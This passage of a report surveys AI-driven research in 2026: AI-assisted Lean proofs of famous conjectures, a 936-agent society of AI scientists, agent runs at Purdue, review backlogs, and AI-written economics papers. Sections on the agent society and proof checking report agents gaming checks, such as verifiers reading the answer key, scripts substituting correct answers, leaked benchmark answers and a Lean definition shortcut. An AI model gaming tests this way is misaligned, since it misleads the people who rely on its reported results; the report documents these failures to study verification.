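On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup without external force, the case the September run left open. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. It starts from an approximate solution, found numerically by a computer, that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Rigorous error estimates then show that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

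The same day, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, but later called that number a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages.

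Few people had expected this so soon. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year.

The work was much less automatic than the August and September runs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. His timeline, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis 41 days later.

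OpenAI's release on 6 October included a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes below x can therefore differ from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this bound to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the maximum error would fall from about 10^14 to about 10^8. OpenAI says that the 7/8 result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

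Alpöge's argument descends from a method that Stepanov developed for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov counted points by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at each of them many times over. If a polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at each of N points, then

N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

A larger multiplicity m gives a stronger bound. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number.

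Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in these chains imitates one degree of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, and writes that Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end.

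So an expert chose the direction and the model did much of the deepest work, the reverse of their roles in Tao's account from March. The model's broad knowledge also seems to have made that deep work possible. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other areas of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Very few people could use all of that in one argument.

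### Old questions and some new approaches

People chose all the famous problems, and OpenAI supplied the list for the October sweep. The agents chose only how to proceed or, in August, which part of a problem to settle for. So none of these results shows that a swarm can find a good research question.

They are better evidence of new approaches. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They hoped to extend that result to fractions by using a certain simple kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. The proof in OpenAI's October release does not need such a definition. It also relies on two other new results from the same release.

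The 7/8 result looks more like a combination. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that language models propose combinations of existing work far more often than human researchers do. In most fields this tendency produces many plausible proposals that are expensive to test, but in mathematics it may be an advantage, because a computer can check whether a combination works.

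The cryptographer Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, goes further and says that the AI systems he has used already produce beautiful new ideas, not just fast calculations. The theta lifts support this view if Alpöge has described the division of work accurately. Persistence mattered too, most clearly in the September run. But two mathematicians and their AI tools produced the November proof of blowup without a force, so such results don't always require a swarm of ten thousand.

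### Why wide search pays when checking is cheap

Suppose an attempt at a problem costs c, checking the answer costs v, and a share p of the attempts is correct. Each correct result then costs

(c + v)/p.

At a success rate of 2%, one correct result takes 50 attempts on average. If an expert needs two days to check each answer, checking all 50 takes 100 days, but if a computer can check each one for a few dollars, checking adds little to the cost of generating them.

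The accuracy of the check matters as much as its price. Suppose 2% of proofs are correct, and a judge accepts all of these along with 10% of the wrong ones. Then only 17% of the accepted proofs are correct (0.02/(0.02 + 0.098)). A checker that never accepts a wrong proof raises this to 100%, however many bad proofs the agents produce. In terms of the earlier screening table, proof checking has a correlation close to 1 with correctness, but it works only after someone has written the proof.

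In his slides *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) gives two further reasons why mathematics suits AI. Proofs don't require physical experiments, and models can learn from an enormous digital literature. He expects AI to perform much worse where success is subjective or depends on the real world, or where there is little data.

Lean makes the checking possible. A proof in Lean is a computer program, and a small core called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

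- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community could answer all four questions within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code, and others did the same with independent versions of Lean. Two programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof.

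The existing Mathlib statement helped greatly because nobody had to trust a new translation of the problem into Lean. Little-known problems usually have no such statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the October results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this takes people who understand each problem, so a broad sweep needs more human checking than a single famous result.

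A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's September result on fluids and found that its Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but the Lean check does not verify the argument that people will read.

The slow stage is now understanding proofs rather than finding them, because a correct proof can still be hard to follow. Alpöge published a short note on his ideas, and one expert told *Quanta Magazine* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that it will take years to distil the ideas. Human experts have already unpacked the proof of the 7/8 result, however, as *Quanta Magazine* reports in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

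AI can also speed up the checking of human proofs. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### The supply of good problems

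Good questions become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce, and Tao (2026) fears that good questions are running out. He compares the situation to a country that is short of drinking water but surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding the 10^(10^10)th digit of π, but most such problems teach nobody anything because they connect to nothing else or are far too easy or too hard for current methods.

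Five days before OpenAI's September announcement, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. The answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. Tao valued the problem mainly as a source of further advances in the field, and an AI-generated solution could settle the question in a way that spoils that value.

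In the same September thread, Tao (2026) also warns that researchers may stop sharing research directions, because a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now attract a huge AI effort that solves it before the original project has had time to develop. He calls the identification of a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource". This is consistent with his claim in March that ideas are almost free, because recognising a promising one still takes judgement.

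There is already some evidence of the race. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result much earlier than planned, and Vakil posted Masullo's draft a year early. Neither case shows that people have stopped sharing ideas, which would be hard to detect.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI is depleting the supply of open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-made list of the most important in mathematics, or 18% in one day. But the model made no progress on more than 90% of the problems it tried. Tao himself points out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after massive spending on computing, and that the supply of possible problems is infinite.

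Solved problems can also lead to new ones. Four other papers in the October release cite the 7/8 result, and at least one follow-up appeared within days. Whether a solution leads to further work probably depends on whether people or agents can extract the ideas from its proof. Until somebody works out why the argument in 17 million lines of code succeeds, the field mostly gets an answer from it, rather than the new methods and questions that a readable proof provides.

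Another difficulty is that nobody can see where AI's limits are. In Tao's view, good problems used to stand out because they were slightly beyond current techniques. AI has reduced these differences in difficulty in many areas, and companies have not revealed which problems their models failed to solve. OpenAI's October release gave the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. This helps, but mathematicians cannot work out which problems are still hard from the number of failures alone.

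### The declaration and the replies

On 11 September, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed a declaration against using mathematical problems as a benchmark. They called AI companies' push to solve such problems "detrimental to the science of mathematics" and to the mathematical community, and asked mathematicians, companies and society to address the matter urgently.

OpenAI responded by announcing an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It drew on the group's advice for the October release and has promised better citations and explanations in later releases.

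Sophie Huiberts (2026) criticizes that release in *This is normal bad work*. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are already well known. She finds that OpenAI failed to credit earlier ideas, split its results across too many papers and published serious errors. Her objection would apply equally to a careless human author. Better writing could answer it, but not Tao's concern about supply, since a well-written solution still removes a problem from the list.

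Gusev and Bernal Neira, who ran their own agents at Purdue University, do not think aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself. They argue that anyone with access to the models can now do it, so it will happen whether or not mathematicians approve. This is convincing for results that need one prompt and three hours, but less so for a run that costs millions of dollars, where a few companies still decide which problems to attack.

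Others are more hopeful. Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds mathematicians' public responses generally positive, although they all expect their daily work to change. Sahai expects every mathematician to soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up, but still concludes that the world will need many more mathematicians.

*Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) responds most directly to the worry about secrecy. It says that senior mathematicians have a duty to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs and to recognise their contributions. Young researchers have the most to lose if they mention a promising direction and a company then solves the problem within days. Recognition would make sharing less risky, but there is no agreed way to give it. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, reserves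 credit for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. None of these practices establishes what credit is due to the person who first saw that a problem was worth attempting.

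## Agents left to choose their own research

People chose the problems in all the best-known mathematical cases. In two experiments from 2026, researchers named only a topic or a field and let the agents choose the questions. One experiment connected 936 agents from 35 laboratories. In the other, two researchers at Purdue University ran agents on a single machine. Both experiments produced work faster than people could check it.

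### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review) from November 2026, reports the larger experiment. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing preprints, led a group that included researchers at MIT, Stanford and ETH Zurich. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the experiment worked.

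It lasted twelve weeks and grew in three stages, from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People in each laboratory supplied the hardware, the budget and the research topics, but had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted 936 studies, with code and data, to a shared server. They also set up 229 chat rooms and exchanged about 9,500 messages, roughly ten per agent.

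The agents reviewed one another's work and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. The ledger lets another agent quickly check that a number in a paper matches the experiment's result, but it can't show that the experiment tested the right thing. Most of the studies trained or examined language models that anyone can download, with no more than 14 billion parameters, so the agents could check results by running code.

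The agents developed some good habits that no one had imposed. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected themselves before publishing a study, making 32 corrections in all. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that the evidence supported their main hypothesis.

### Checking with and without the code

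In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor and other agents as referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each paper. In one test, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent editor concluded that such referees cannot distinguish weaknesses that a paper discloses from those it hides.

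An objection from these referees is therefore weak evidence of a flaw by itself. If half of all submissions have the flaw, an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 52%. Authors would fare about as badly whether they admitted a weakness or hid it.

Agents were much better at reviewing submissions when they read the code. While the referees were offline because the journal had run out of credit for AI models, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program that was meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the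 leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned a study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees were useful for suggesting what to test, though they couldn't tell which suspicions were right. The minor criticisms were also worth running, since they accounted for almost a quarter of the overturned conclusions.

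Running code helped less with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed, although an experiment too small to detect an effect also gives a null result. In one case, an overloaded service returned thousands of error messages, and agents plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many of the agents also ran on related models and missed the same kinds of errors. According to Maier, the agents were reliable at checking numbers against outputs and code against claims, but much less reliable at judging what the numbers meant.

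### How new the work was

The group compared the agents' work with human research in two ways. In the first, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored 2.08 points higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence, 2.01 higher for experimental rigour and 1.27 higher for reproducibility. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

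Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The replication process may therefore explain the advantage, and other groups of agents or people might achieve the same results by adopting it.

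There is also good reason to distrust the ratings. The group tested 21 AI judges that read only text, and all of them failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. The two Gemini judges, which also read only text, gave the agents their largest advantage over the human papers for well-calibrated claims, even though most of the agents' abstracts on null results overclaimed. The human papers may have overclaimed even more, but the judges may also have rewarded careful-sounding language. The 0.39-point novelty gap in their ratings is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

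The second comparison covered the agents' largest research topic, continual learning, which studies how a model can keep learning new things without forgetting old ones. The group compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| Share of papers | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
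| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built, and stopped there. When agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark for the rest of the field.

This comparison is unfair to the agents, because conferences select for new methods and nobody had selected the agent studies. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose that only 20% of submitted papers contain something new, and that a conference accepts a quarter of submissions. Even if the conference accepted all of the papers with something new, they would make up only 80% of the papers it accepted, compared with the 90% that the group found. Incentives may explain some of the rest, since agents that earn full credit for a negative result have less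 reason to look for a fix.

The agents also rarely built on one another's work. Their chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader. If the best results depend on long chains of earlier ones, as in the two searches that Chai simulated, agents like these would seldom reach them.

### One prompt and a folder of papers

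Gusev and Bernal Neira used a much simpler set-up at Purdue. Earlier in 2026 they had built several generations of research tools that relied on them to supply the ideas, point to the literature and check each result before the work moved on. These tools never produced enough to judge. After Claude's result on the zeta function, they tried removing themselves from the process.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the agents a scope, which could be a narrow topic or a whole field, and sometimes added the interests of a named researcher. The agents usually assembled their own collection of papers first. They had full use of the computer and could install software. In the main prompt, Gusev and Bernal Neira asked for substantial, original and correct contributions, and put importance ahead of the number of results. They required a fresh agent with no memory of the work to review every result. They also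 told the agents to keep negative results and to continue working after reaching a publishable result. In later prompts, they asked for paper drafts or for proofs in Lean. They supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no scientific errors.

Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, while the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents kept starting more agents, and thousands took part across all the runs. Four subscriptions cost $800 a month in total. At the two companies' per-token prices, the first four weeks of work would have cost more than $15,000, or at least $330 for each potential paper.

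| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics | 2 | 1 | 59 |

The first two areas belong to optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution under constraints, which is Gusev and Bernal Neira's field. These areas account for 37 of the 45 potential papers and 19 of the 22 drafts, so the runs provide much less evidence about physical science than about optimisation. In a sixth area, catalysis, the agents considered more than thirty directions and proposed eight experimental programmes, but nobody has carried out any of the experiments.

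The agents chose sensible questions, but often ones that people had already asked. This is unsurprising, since they looked for problems in a collection of papers. Their boldest claims include disproving a published conjecture about approximations in optimisation and answering open questions about the pooling problem, which concerns blending liquids in shared tanks.

Most of the other claims are ordinary steps beyond earlier work. One draft is about how large a heat reservoir must be for a system of N particles to behave as if the reservoir were infinite while two phases coexist. A size of about N² was already known to be enough, and the agents claim that N^(3/2) is the exact scale for the systems they studied. For a million particles, this would reduce the sufficient size from about 10¹² to about 10⁹. Such a result could be useful to specialists, but it doesn't open a new area of research.

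### What people checked and what they didn't

Every result in the Purdue runs passed at least one review by a fresh agent, sometimes one running another company's model. Some claims also have Lean proofs, but Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts. They read only part of the material and found no major scientific errors in that part. They do not know how much of the rest is correct, and they have not established how much of it is new or useful.

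Passing an automatic check may not be enough, as one of the agents' own corrections shows. The agents built a program that calculates lower bounds for optimisation problems and attaches a certificate to each for another program to verify. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, but an agent reviewing the work later found that the verifier had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the bounds passed the repaired verifier, so 30% of the certificates had been invalid, although nobody showed any of the bounds to be false. A new run then certified 203.

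Agents found every known error in the material before a person looked at it. But no person independently reviewed the same work, so nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate how long it would take to finish the job. If each of the 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes needs three working days, the total is

53 × 3 = 159 working days,

which is more than seven months for one person. Three days is short for a paper-length proof, so the real figure is probably higher. In four weeks, a full-time reviewer would get through about seven items. If the agents produced another 53 in that time, the backlog would grow by 46. The agents could probably go faster, too, because they spent most of the few weeks waiting for their subscriptions' usage limits to reset.

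Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that, in fields like theirs, agents could already take over much of the routine theoretical work. This is more a reasonable guess than a finding, because so much of the agents' output is unchecked. Even if only a third of the 45 potential papers held up, those 15 papers would still be impressive, equal to several years' work for a researcher who publishes a few a year. But somebody would have to review all 45 to find them.

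### How far agents can relieve reviewers

Other projects have run into the same backlog. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that extracted about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and used automatic grading to select 77 results, of which experts reviewed only 15. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

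Agents could do the reviewing, and the human standard they would have to match is fairly low. In controlled trials, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Agents are cheap enough to review everything several times, and they can rerun calculations that a human referee would accept without checking.

*No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a system that makes review keep up with production. In MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents, an agent earns the right to publish only by writing adequate reviews of other work. The server draws reviewers from different model families where possible.

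Variety matters because similar reviewers make similar mistakes. If each reviewer misses an error with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then k reviewers all miss it with probability

q^k.

The text-only referees in the society missed 5 of 16 flaws, so q, the chance that a referee misses a flaw, is about 0.31. Nine independent referees would all miss the same flaw about once in 35,000 cases. But one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite found that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes, and two independent referees would both miss a flaw about one time in ten. Adding a different kind of check, such as running the code, should therefore help much more than a tenth similar judge.

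Proof checkers differ most from other checks because they don't rely on a model's judgement at all. But agents can exploit a badly chosen definition. In one swarm, the proof checker Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, not a real proof. A person or another agent still has to read the definitions, although this is much quicker than reading the whole proof. In physics or engineering, a proof also can't establish that its assumptions describe the real system.

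For everything else, Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted and publish the error rate. As a rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen papers contain no errors, the error rate in the whole collection is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% therefore takes about 60 papers, or 180 working days at three days each. Sampling would save no time on a collection the size of Purdue's, but for 5,000 papers it would replace 15,000 days of work.

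### Why importance is harder to check

A random sample can show that most of a collection is correct, but it is a poor way to find the few results that matter. If one paper in a hundred is important, a random sample of 60 has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them.

Correct results can also have little value. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a semi-autonomous attempt at 700 Erdős problems that flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that people graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries. A proof checker could have identified the correct solutions, but not which of them were new or would interest a mathematician.

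A proof is correct or incorrect whatever anyone does with it later, but a result becomes important largely because other people can use it. Judging importance in advance requires knowing what researchers in a field are trying to do and guessing where the field will go next, and experts often disagree. AI judges are not yet a good substitute, since their ratings correlated only weakly with those of the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed. *NeuriCo*, which describes 180 agent runs on more than 60 machine learning ideas, reports that the agents were good at reviewing literature and honest about null results but could not judge the quality of research.

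Gusev and Bernal Neira see no reason why agents should stay worse than people at judging importance. They suggest checking the judgments of both against later outcomes, such as whether anyone uses or replicates a result. This test is right in principle but slow. The agents in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments could learn from a score within hours, but it may take years for anyone to find a use for a theorem. A swarm that chooses its own questions needs some estimate of their importance before it starts.

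People are unlikely to solve the problem by reading everything, even if institutions ask them to. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a signature from somebody who has read a paper looks the same as one from somebody who hasn't. If careers depended on how much people reviewed, the easiest course would be to approve papers without reading them.

They would rather publish each claim with a record of its checks, so that readers can tell a machine-checked theorem from one that no person has read. This could also save effort on writing. They roughly estimate that turning results into papers took more tokens than obtaining them, partly because five new reviewers examined each stage. But a short record would not help readers decide which claims deserve attention. A paper's introduction, though promotional, is at least meant to explain why a result matters.

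### Two papers a month

Scientific institutions have begun to limit how much people can submit. The largest example is arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post preprints. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

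Since 1 October 2026, each submitter can send only two new papers a month to arXiv. Boboris explains that people could once write independent papers only so fast, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who greatly exceeded that pace. AI has removed that limit. The new rule is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large groups can get around it by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) quickly noticed.

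Under a cap of two papers a month, one person would need 11 months to post the 22 drafts from Purdue and almost two years to post all 45 potential papers. Still, the cap is fairly close to the rate at which authors could check their own work. At three days per paper, checking two takes six working days, which is about as much as a researcher with other duties could manage in a month.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people are doing. Somebody who uses AI tools and automated experiments may reach a sound result every few days, and even rejected papers count towards the two-paper limit. The criticism is fair, because the limit treats careful and careless authors alike. But it also makes authors choose their two best papers, and they are better placed to do that than a volunteer moderator.

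### Asking authors to explain themselves

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has tried to test whether authors understand what they submit. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the reasons for studying them. The committee worried about a flood of mediocre papers and about speakers who can't answer basic questions.

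Submissions had already risen sharply at other conferences. SODA, another theory conference, received 50% more in a year, and ICLR, a large machine learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list of submissions contains 1,665, even though the new rules limit each author to five. If every paper needs three reviews, each of the committee's 99 members is responsible for about 50, some of which they can pass to outside reviewers.

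All listed authors must be human, and their names and papers are public. STOC's call for papers allows authors to use AI if they disclose any substantial use, and reviewers to use it with the authors' consent. The call also required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the deadline. Under arXiv's monthly cap, a sole author of five papers could not have submitted them all in one month. According to the explanation of the policies, the organisers post the papers instead.

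The most unusual rule requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the problem and its relevance, the main ideas of the proof, and why the results are interesting. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

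This is an easy way to restore a check that used to happen automatically. When a proof took months to find, the author had almost certainly understood it before anyone else saw it. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven for each committee member, far less than reading the papers. The videos also make a person argue that the work is important, which a proof checker can't assess. But viewers can't question a recorded talk, so an author could rehearse a script written by a model and still be unable to answer the first question from the audience in Atlanta.

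## AI-written economics papers and the quality of their questions

Economists have no proof checker, and no program can score a study of a new tax within hours. The value of such a study depends heavily on its question. The largest collection of AI-written economics papers suggests that agents still struggle to produce good questions, although Tao said in March 2026 that AI had made producing ideas almost effortless. AI agents at the University of Zurich's Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) wrote 1,000 of these papers between January and April 2026.

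### How Project APE writes and ranks papers

Governments adopt far more policies than economists ever evaluate, because each evaluation takes trained people months or years. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott started the project to find out whether agents could do the whole job. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a process run by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with help from 11 other models:

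- Claude proposes policy questions, and other models help to rank them.
- It downloads public data, such as surveys and government records. If the data for a question are unavailable, it switches to another question.
- It writes the analysis code, estimates the policy's effect and drafts a paper.
- Other models criticise the methods, theory, tables and prose, and Claude revises the paper.
- Further checks scan the code for invented data and test whether it reproduces the results.

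People also had some influence on the early papers. According to Big Muddy's February blog post *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), each paper's files recorded a user's answers about the policy area, the statistical method and how much risk to take.

Finished papers enter a tournament with 43 recent papers by humans from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, compares two papers at a time with authorship hidden. It judges each pair once in each order, because models can favour whichever paper comes first. A rating system then estimates each paper's quality, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. It ranks papers by μ − 3σ, so a paper needs consistent wins to rank highly.

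In February, AI papers won only 3.5% of their head-to-head matches against human papers. By April, human papers were winning about 83% of these matches, but the project has changed its judge since February, so the AI papers' higher win rate is not a clean measure of progress.

### The method most of the papers use

About three-quarters of the AI papers estimate a policy's effect by difference-in-differences. Suppose one region introduces a training subsidy, and its employment rate rises from 60% to 66%. In a neighbouring region without the subsidy, the rate rises from 62% to 65%. The estimated effect is

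(66 − 60) − (65 − 62) = 3 percentage points.

Comparing each region with its own past removes any fixed difference between them. Subtracting the neighbour's change removes whatever affected both, such as a national recovery. The method assumes that, without the subsidy, the first region would have followed the same trend as its neighbour. If the first region was already catching up by 2 points, the true effect is only 1. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the researcher has to know enough about both places to choose a believable comparison.

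Agents are good at the mechanical part of empirical research. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall describes giving Claude his 2020 study of voting by mail. Claude reproduced all twelve main estimates, added data from newer elections and drafted a paper in under an hour, whereas the original had taken several months. A doctoral student who repeated the work by hand found some mistakes, but Claude's data correlated above 0.99 with the student's. Hall had already supplied the question, the method and the comparison.

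Other tests with fixed questions give similar results. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) summarises a study by Serafin Grundl in which economists and three AI systems estimated the same effects. The two groups' median estimates were similar, but the economists produced more extreme estimates. AI reviewers ranked all three systems above the economists, though they may favour work that resembles their own.

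### Dividing the gap into ideas and execution

If agents can carry out a standard analysis, their papers may be losing to human papers because their questions are weaker. Li (2026) tested this in *The Ideation Bottleneck* on 912 APE papers and 41 of the human papers, using only AI judges.

To score the ideas, Li had a language model summarize each paper's abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words, covering the question, the gap in knowledge, the research design and the intended contribution, but not the results. Two models trained on past publication decisions then estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional", the highest of four grades, and Li averaged their estimates. To score execution, Li gave the full papers and a detailed marking scheme to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model that judges the tournament.

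The last column of the table gives each gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Measure | Human papers | AI papers | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea: probability of "exceptional" | 47.1% | 16.5% | 2.23 |
| Execution: overall score (1–5) | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why the effect arises and where it applies | 4.20 | 3.32 | 1.43 |
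| Data quality | 4.85 | 4.03 | 1.05 |
| Research design | 4.41 | 3.69 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 4.24 | 3.71 | 0.74 |
| Writing | 4.88 | 4.58 | 0.55 |
| Checking whether results survive other choices | 3.98 | 3.91 | 0.08 |

Li then divided the idea gap by the sum of the two main gaps:

2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 0.71.

On this calculation, ideas account for 71% of the difference in quality and execution for 29%. Only seven AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both scores. About a quarter of the human papers would do so if the two scores were unrelated. The idea gap is the reverse of the one in the Stanford experiment on language-processing research, where experts rated machine ideas as more novel than human ones.

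### How firm the 71% is

The calculation Li calls a variance decomposition is only a ratio of two effect sizes, and other reasonable formulas give different answers. Variance depends on squared differences, and squaring the two gaps raises the share for ideas to 86%. Execution scores correlated more strongly with a paper's tournament rank than idea scores did (0.40 versus 0.22), and weighting each gap by its correlation lowers the share for ideas to a little over half.

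The choice of judges probably matters more than the formula. The idea judges are models that were trained on the prestige of the journals that had published earlier work, mostly in management research. The human papers had already passed the kind of selection these models were trained to predict, while the AI papers had not passed any journal's selection. The judges' grades are also hard to take literally. One of the two judges put 73% of the human papers in the top grade, even though only nine of the 41 came from the *American Economic Review* and the judges' instructions place the *American Economic Journal* series in the second grade.

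Li also scored ideas as they appeared in finished papers, whereas the Stanford group scored its ideas before anyone carried them out. An economist may spend years on a paper, changing the question when the data show something more interesting and rewriting the introduction after each round of criticism. Part of the gap may therefore come from work done after the first idea.

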